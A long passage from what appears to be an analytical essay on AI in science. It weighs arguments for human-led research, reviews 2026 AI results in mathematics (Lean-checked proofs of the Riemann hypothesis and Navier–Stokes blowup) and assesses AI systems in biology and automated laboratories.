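| Interpreting the trial | Suggest other readings of the results | A named author decides what they mean and can defend this without AI |
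| Reviewing the paper | Check the statistics and references | A named reviewer evaluates the central argument |

If the trial succeeded, doctors could prescribe the drug at once. Researchers would describe it as verified but not understood in papers about it, and would have to do the same in any later argument that relied on it. Funders would then pay people to work out the mechanism. They would give priority to findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, and a drug that patients take for decades would probably qualify.

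An effective dose of lithium is close to a toxic one, so patients need regular blood tests. If researchers knew exactly how lithium worked, they might be able to design a safer drug with the same benefit.

Read strictly, the first part of the test seems to forbid handing over the discovery, because nobody can explain why the drug works. Heidari and Mohseni avoid this by saying that their framework controls what scientists may record as understood, not which technologies society may use. Much of what the test appears to forbid is therefore allowed, as long as scientists don't label it as understood.

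The label "verified but not understood" also hides a difference between drugs. Psychiatrists cannot fully explain lithium's effect, but they understand how clinical trials work. They can defend the claim that it helps patients, and anyone who doubts the claim can run another trial. Suppose that an AI also designed the trial for the new drug and analysed the data by a method that no one could follow. Doctors would then be unable to explain the effect or check whether it existed. If an independent team repeated the trial and got the same result, both drugs would have the same label, but the new one would leave patients much more dependent on the AI. Separate labels would be better, one for whether people can explain a finding and another for whether they can contest it.

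### Which arguments survive the cost of delay

The argument from meaning fails in medicine if keeping people in charge of research delays treatments. By the earlier malaria estimate, a modest treatment would save about 60,000 more lives if it arrived one year sooner. The satisfaction of researchers would not justify such a delay. Losing their work would still be a real harm to them, and a reason to help them find other meaningful work, but not a reason to slow the research. The argument can hold in fields like astrophysics, where no one dies because of a delay, though funders would be paying people for work that machines could do for less money.

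One way to defend human research without accepting slower progress is to argue that autonomous AI would not save much time. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) argues that people already know enough to act on climate change, and that AI produces a lot of poor or irrelevant output that people must sort through. He wants "AI in the loop", where machines check and strengthen people's research instead of people checking research by machines. His point about climate change is reasonable, since policy is often the obstacle there. But people don't yet have a complete plan for curing most cancers, and his objection about quality no longer holds if AI is better at research, as Heidari and Mohseni assume.

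A more durable reason to keep human researchers, given in *Math after AI*, is that nobody can tell in advance which curiosity-driven research will be useful. In 1940, the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Number theory later became the basis of public-key cryptography, and GPS depends on relativity. If machines took over all such research, people might have to wait decades to find out whether the research was still as valuable. This supports keeping human research as insurance, but it doesn't support slowing the machines, since a society could pay for both.

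The first objection Heidari and Mohseni consider is the harm caused by delay. Their main reply is that doctors can use a treatment while scientists are still trying to explain it. They add that using what nobody understands has its own drawback, because people give up the ability to foresee and correct its consequences. In the extreme, humanity's survival may depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. They concede that extreme urgency can justify putting speed before understanding.

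The first reply deals only with delay after a discovery. If researchers must understand a method before they adopt it, and a better method is beyond them, they will find the drug later or not at all. For such cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent-need track, in which people would still choose the goals but AI could investigate and interpret the results without waiting for people to understand. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives must make the decision democratically. Scientists must disclose the decision and give priority to understanding the results later.

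It isn't clear what counts as exceptional. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people every year, which is appalling but not unusual. If it qualifies, so do many other diseases, and the exception will cover much of medical research. Otherwise, people will sometimes die because of the rule. The broad exception seems better, because patients lose little if scientists explain a drug after it has passed its trials, provided that people outside the AI system can still check those trials and withdraw the drug.

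With that change, the argument for protecting society's ability to check and direct science still holds, mainly because that ability can also save lives. A drug that nobody can explain may be the quickest way to help patients this year, but somebody has to be able to act when it fails. The argument for self-determination also holds, because setting research goals takes little time compared with doing the research. The intrinsic value of understanding cannot justify a delay that leads to deaths, but it is another reason to explain the results afterwards.

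Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining results that already work still takes resources away from finding new ones. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 projects a year and uses ten of them to explain existing drugs. If one search in twenty finds a useful drug, the world would get one fewer new drug every two years. The explanations may make up for some of this loss, because a known mechanism can suggest better drugs and warn doctors about dangerous side effects. Nobody has measured whether these benefits would make up for the whole loss when machines do the searching.

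The surviving argument also wouldn't save the kind of work Togelius wants to protect. If it is right, enough people must set goals, check results and explain them, but people need not make the discoveries. They would still need to do some research themselves, because people can't check work they never learned to do. But Heidari and Mohseni's rules let scientists delegate more as they become more competent, so students would do the most science by hand.

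## What the results in mathematics and theoretical computer science show

The most dramatic AI results of 2026 came in mathematics and theoretical computer science, mainly because a computer can check a proof. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program called a kernel can check each step in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

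Reliable checks matter most when nearly all attempts fail. Suppose a fraction p of a system's attempted proofs are correct, and a checker accepts all of these but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted proof is correct is then

P(correct | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and a human referee misses the error in 5% of wrong proofs, an accepted proof has only a 2% chance of being correct. If an automated checker misses the error in one wrong proof in a billion, the chance is above 99.999%. A system with such a checker can make millions of failed attempts without anyone having to read them.

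Checking a formal proof is also fast. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through all of it in under 28 minutes. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish them.

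Clear verdicts also help developers train models. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that reinforcement learning, a common training method, rewards a model for good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour. A correct solution to a mathematical problem is easy to reward, but the researchers expected many other tasks to be harder to judge.

Until recently, few mathematicians used proof checkers for major results because a formal proof took so long to write. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard began a project to formalise the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and expected it to take a community of mathematicians several years. Anthropic reports that Claude formalised the proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

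A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to confirm this, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. Mistakes in translating a statement into formal language are easy to make. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one.

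### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, gives some idea of how fast the systems improved. Its problems are hard and have definite answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

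But the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, and a model can answer correctly without a complete proof. Open problems are a better test. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians checked the result. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly 2,000 dollars.

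OpenAI then did the same on a much larger scale. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try and, on October 6, released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. For those results, nobody had to suggest a method or choose between approaches.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI listed about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved and reported results for special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems that OpenAI tried. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which a system might find by searching through many cases.

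Each result took an average of about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 100 to 1,000 dollars. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about 1,100 to 11,000 dollars for each problem that gave it something to publish, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

Some of the results are more secure than others. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research mathematics. It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders have to take the company's word for how little people helped with the rest.

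### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's best-known result took much more human direction. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure (divided by its density), ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with the speed at some point growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, allowed a smooth outside force in a proof of blowup. A blowup is harder to produce in the unforced problem, where f is zero. Without viscosity, the equations become the simpler Euler equations.

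According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, so they set agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can blow up. The staff also assigned some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours.

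The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later shared the most useful insights between groups. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that the computing cost an estimated several million dollars.

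OpenAI says its staff mostly decided where the agents should search and left the mathematics to them. But the main strategy came from two other people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that they build a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to the flow. The more slowly varying parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates, and then the next one begins. By 2023, they had used this method to produce a blowup in the Euler equations, but it required a force that was not smooth. The AI systems found a way to make the force smooth.

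Credit for that step is in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used AI models to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and announced the proof hours before OpenAI announced its result. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes follows a similar method, although OpenAI says its Euler proof is completely different.

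OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort and that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem. It denies that its staff or agents saw their unpublished work. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Whoever is right, OpenAI's result does not show that a machine could have found this approach without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

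On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations. Both results have Lean versions. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says the Navier–Stokes proof made heavy use of AI and followed one of the routes mathematicians expected. The proof starts with a computer-built flow that almost solves the equations and repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

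### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros in this strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is ½.

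AI systems approached the problem in three steps over about three months. In August, Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 ideas without success before it coordinated about 60 subagents. The staff contributed only encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

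OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver that narrows towards the edge of the strip. By symmetry, the new theorem excludes an eighth of the strip on each side. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for this result, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the proof needed far more than three hours of computing.

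Alpöge instead spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis, which had interested him since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started Claude on a simpler version of the setting, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore seems to have depended on ideas from both Alpöge and Claude. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

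Although Alpöge released only the Lean code, other mathematicians could check it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement had to express the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. People had put it there as part of a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof.
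2. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code had to prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof could not depend on a bug in Lean. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

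Torres reports that on the same day, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which had no formal version. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Mathematicians had to work out whether those reports were right, whereas the checks on Alpöge's much longer proof left little to dispute.

### A new algorithm and an old search method

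In theoretical computer science, there is a better case that AI supplied the main idea. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. If the points are towns and the weights are distances, it is the set of direct cables between towns that joins them all with the least cable. Researchers wanted an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one in the 1990s, but it relied on random choices. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without using random choices.

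On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that reaches the goal without random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Their statement is strong evidence that the main ideas came from the AI, since researchers have little reason to understate their own part. Because Chazelle's algorithm was already so fast, the improvement matters more in theory than in practice.

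The recent records for elliptic curves are weaker evidence of new ideas. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. From the solution x = 3, y = 5, a standard construction generates all the other solutions in fractions, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 needs 32 independent starting solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November.

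The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, when he found a curve of rank at least 28. The record rose by only one in the next 18 years, so AI clearly made the search faster. But people still supplied the method, and the problem is almost ideal for a machine that learns from results that are easy to check. Anyone can verify a new record by confirming that the listed solutions fit the equation and are independent. The searches also cannot show whether ranks have an upper limit, because finding a curve of higher rank would not prove that there is no limit.

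### How much people steered

The table lists the main results roughly from least to most human steering. The order of the last few rows is uncertain because the people involved have not published full records of their work with AI.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Source of the key idea | What people did during the search | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematicians who knew the answers | AI | Nothing | Compared answers |
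| Most of OpenAI's October results | OpenAI, from known open problems | AI, using published methods | Wrote one prompt | Lean for 42% of the whole release |
| August bound on zeta zeros | Anthropic asked for the full hypothesis | AI, extending earlier work | Gave encouragement | Lean and expert review |
| Minimum spanning trees | A long-standing problem | AI, according to the authors | Very little | The authors verified it |
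| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI, after a rumour | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa; AI completed it | Divided the problem, moved agents and shared insights | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | A known strategy, with heavy use of AI | Worked with AI | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Guided the search for months | Lean and several independent checkers |
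| Elliptic-curve ranks | People seeking records | Elkies | Used AI to search with his method | Tested the listed solutions |

The table doesn't show whether hard problems still need human guidance, even though the two most famous ones are both in its lower half. Nobody has reported giving the same model the Riemann hypothesis with and without an expert and comparing the results. The August attempt came closest to a run without an expert. It used 31 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces), while OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,000 times as many. Its failure may have had more to do with using fewer tokens, or an earlier model, than with the lack of an expert.

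### Proving statements and posing them

Mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so AI can clearly help with more than easy proofs. The October release also shows that a system can often, though not reliably, work without guidance once it has a precise statement to prove. OpenAI had nothing to publish on about 91% of the problems it tried, although most human mathematicians would do far worse on the same list.

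Several Millennium Prize Problems also remained open in late November, according to a Yam News report. They included P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. OpenAI had published partial results on two others, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Its agents had worked on all the open Millennium problems in September, but staff moved them to Navier–Stokes within days, so their failure to solve the others is weak evidence of a limit on their abilities.

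There is less evidence that AI can pose good problems. People had stated almost every problem in the table before an AI system worked on it. The August bound is the partial exception, because Anthropic's staff asked for one theorem and the model produced a different one. But mathematicians had been raising that bound for decades, so the model did not have to recognise a new question.

Theory-building is harder to judge, because any long proof requires a system to invent intermediate statements, and some of these are useful elsewhere. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the theorem about zeros above 7/8. A famous result from 1970 is that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Another paper extends this result to fractions, and its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. AI systems have therefore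 begun to build on their own work, although nobody had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

A theory also needs definitions that are useful for problems its inventor never considered. Lean can check what follows from a definition but not whether the definition is worth having, so developers have no quick check on which to base rewards in training. They might use a substitute that a computer can measure, such as how much a new definition shortens existing proofs. That would favour tidy definitions over ones that open up a new subject, but it suggests that the difficulty is not permanent.

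Mathematicians often value a problem for the theory they develop while trying to solve it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer itself would have little direct use. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be a better source of advances. Tao reports that, on a very early analysis, it appears to use the full power of the Langlands program, a set of deep connections between number theory and other parts of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in the proof, but extracting them from the code will take time.

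## What the results in experimental science show, and what slows them

Computer programs can check some mathematical proofs quickly, but in most of science, such as testing whether a drug slows a disease, someone has to run an experiment and wait for the result. AI systems have still contributed to several findings in biology that survived early laboratory tests. People did part of the work in each case, and it is often hard to tell how much the AI added.

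### Systems that propose experiments

In May 2026, Nature published papers on two AI systems for biology: Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. Both suggest hypotheses and experiments, but people have to do the laboratory work.

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. One agent generates hypotheses, another criticises them with the help of a literature search, and others rank them in debates and improve the best ones. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, as chess players do. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system worked. But the ratings come from the system's own comparisons, so they are not independent evidence that the hypotheses got better.

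For 11 of the goals, experts compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three ordinary language models and ranked the four from best (1) to worst (4). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would have given each system an average of about 2.5, so this result is only weak evidence that Co-Scientist's ideas are better.

The laboratory tests are more informative. In the first, the team gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 highest-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and picked five to test on cells in a dish. Three reduced the cells' survival. One of them, the melanoma drug binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. It had already done little in a clinical trial for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.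 Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but tests on cells in a dish can't show whether that would work.

For a harder test, the team asked for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. The concentration of KIRA6 that halved cell survival was 10 nanomolar for one leukaemia line, compared with 180 for control cells. For a second line it was 144, only slightly lower than for the control cells. For the other two it was 870 and 1,750, so a dose strong enough to affect them would have harmed the control cells first.

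Gottweis and colleagues report no comparison with drugs that oncologists had picked without Co-Scientist, so it is unclear whether three successes out of five is better than sensible guesses would achieve.

Co-Scientist also suggested drug targets for liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Cirrhosis kills more than 1.4 million people a year, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Experts selected three targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already used to treat cancer.

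In another test, a few microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They had already found that the pieces use the tails of many different viruses, but had not yet published this. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This is good evidence that it can reason its way to an unpublished answer. But it could have saved the researchers only the time needed to think of the hypothesis, since they supplied the question and the hypothesis still needed experiments to confirm it.

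### Robin and a drug for blindness

FutureHouse's system, Robin, does more of the research cycle, because it also analyses results and uses them to choose the next experiment. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms and chose one. It planned to find drugs that help certain cells behind the retina swallow and clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 existing drugs.

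People tested five of the top candidates, and one, Y-27632, made the cells clear more debris. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug had switched on, and proposed a second set of drugs, ten of which people tested. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma.

Robin's analysis of the data found that cells given ripasudil cleared 7.5 times as much as untreated cells, while a human analysis put the figure at 1.75. Both show an increase, but the difference matters to a researcher deciding whether to spend years on a drug. Robin can run ten separate analyses of the same data and look for agreement, which helps with random variation but not with an error that all ten share. Ghareeb and colleagues also say that Robin needs carefully written instructions from experts to analyse data reliably.

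The published version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), adds a second drug, KL001, and calls the approach "semi-autonomous". *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) had called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". That seems too strong, because people chose the disease, decided how many of the drugs to test and replaced the material that Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow. Still, Robin supplied the main hypotheses. The project took two and a half months from the first idea for Robin to a finished paper.

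The discovery's originality is debatable. The papers Robin reviewed included one showing that Y-27632 helps such cells clear debris, and ripasudil belongs to the same family of drugs. FutureHouse's researchers believe that nobody had previously proposed drugs from that family for this disease. They also said in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the finding was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously surprising move by AlphaGo. Nobody has yet shown that either drug helps patients with the disease.

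Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, quoted in Clinical Laboratory International, sees the two systems as "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". King is more cautious and points out that neither can run experiments automatically. With Robin, the AI did much of the science and people did the pipetting, which is the opposite of what he hopes for.

### What happens when people try AI's ideas

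An idea can impress experts and still fail in practice. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a project on language models, which came from either a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the project and writing a short paper, and could not change the central method. Reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had scored the ideas alone in an earlier study.

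| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started with much higher scores than the human ideas but lost their whole lead. Their scores fell much more, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. They finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that final gap could easily be due to chance.

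Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these scores are out of date. Newer models have produced ideas that worked, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's algorithm for minimum spanning trees. But researchers publish their successes, whereas Si and colleagues also counted the failures. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is about whether the range of ideas from models resembles the range in published papers, not whether the ideas work. The 2025 experiment took its participants about 4,400 hours, which helps explain why such tests are rare. Current agents could do much of that work, at least where the experiments run on computers, so repeating the experiment should now take people much less time.

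The finding about human judgement is less likely to go out of date. Scores for the ideas alone barely predicted scores for the finished projects. Expert approval of a system's hypotheses, as with Co-Scientist, is therefore weak evidence that the hypotheses are good until someone tests them.

### A language model running a laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks removed people from most of the experimental cycle in their work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins outside living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, collect the contents (called lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with sugars, salts and other chemicals. The number of possible recipes is enormous, and the ingredients interact.

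Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of test mixtures, and software rejected designs the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed and incubated the rest, and the results went back to GPT-5. The lab tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one made a fluorescent test protein for 422 dollars a gram, 40% less than the previous record of 698 dollars. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

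Besides loading the machines, people wrote the programs that controlled the robots, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, and changed several solutions so that the robots could measure them more accurately or so that less material would settle out. After the third round, they switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and a copy of the paper that described the previous record. Performance then jumped, but all these changes came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the jump was due to GPT-5. The record figures come from tests that people carried out by hand in small tubes.

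The cost calculation is worth looking at closely:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The earlier recipe cost 1,676 dollars per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein, or about 698 dollars per gram. GPT-5's best recipe cost roughly 1,283 dollars per litre and yielded 3.04 grams, or about 422 dollars per gram. Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The Ginkgo laboratory's standard procedure used less of both, with lysate making up 25% of the mixture instead of 30%, and DNA at 5 nanomolar instead of 8.7. By the published figures, these two reductions account for about five-sixths of the saving per litre, and they seem to have come from the procedure, not from GPT-5. GPT-5 found mixtures that produced more protein despite containing less of the expensive ingredients.

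GPT-5 also deserves credit for some of the chemistry, because it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that recipe depended on before seeing the earlier paper. Only two of the 480 plates in the main experiment had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in the wells.

Smith and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with ordinary optimisation software, which earlier researchers had used on the same problem, so the experiment shows that a language model can run this kind of search, but not that it is the best tool. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also notes that the result concerns one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, and only six appeared in larger amounts.

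This is Level Three automation on King's revised scale, because people set the goal and the available experiments. Like the robot Eve, it improved a process without needing to explain anything. OpenAI has since reported similar work in chemistry with the company Molecule.one, using GPT-5.4 as a "near-autonomous AI chemist" to improve a reaction used in making drugs.

### Proteins designed by a general model

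Small proteins that stick to a chosen target, known as binders, can be starting points for drugs. Researchers usually design them with specialised AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design binders by reasoning and writing code.

GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and selected the candidates to test. The company Onava made 322 of the proteins and found that 35, or 10.9%, bound their targets. iFeng's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 protein-design preprint* (2026), from a Chinese news site, compares this with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used partly different targets, and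 some targets are much easier than others. oaoage's *OpenAI designs proteins with GPT-6* (2026), from a Japanese site, lists the successes by target. Of the 35 proteins, 18 bound the same target, and only one bound the hardest target.

The models did better when they started from something that already worked. They redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that touch the target, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound to it. In a computer test of building proteins around a required structure, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7%, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2.

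These results are more impressive for their breadth than for their success rate. OpenAI did not build the GPT-6 models specifically for biology, yet they came fairly close to matching a tool that specialists built for this one job. But sticking to a target is only an early requirement for a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether the protein also sticks to other things, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe.

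### How much can faster thinking help?

In all these projects, AI sped up the thinking more than the physical work. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out what speeding up one part of a job does for the whole:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that part. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 30 days of reading, planning and analysis. If AI does those 30 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.3 days, but the other 70 days remain, so the whole project is only 1.4 times faster. If AI instead speeds up 90 days of the work by the same factor, the project takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times faster.

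| Share of time AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A better model therefore barely speeds up a project that spends most of its time on experiments, but it greatly speeds up work in mathematics, where almost everything can be done on a computer.

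The same reasoning applies to money. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, had AI agents design psychology studies, collect data online from 288 people, analyse it and write the papers. People chose the field and supplied tests that psychologists had already validated. Each study took the agents about 17 hours and cost 114 dollars, but paying the participants cost about 4,500 dollars. If the AI had been free, a study that collected its own data would have been only about 2.5% cheaper. (Two of the three studies reused the data from the first, which is a much better way to save money.)

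Amdahl's law is simple arithmetic, so nobody disputes it. The dispute is about whether the physical work has to stay the same size. If AI also shrinks that work by a factor k, the formula becomes

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) / k + p / s)

With p = 0.3, s = 100 and k = 5, the speedup is 7 instead of 1.4. So the important question for a laboratory science is how large k can get.

### Fewer, parallel and simulated experiments

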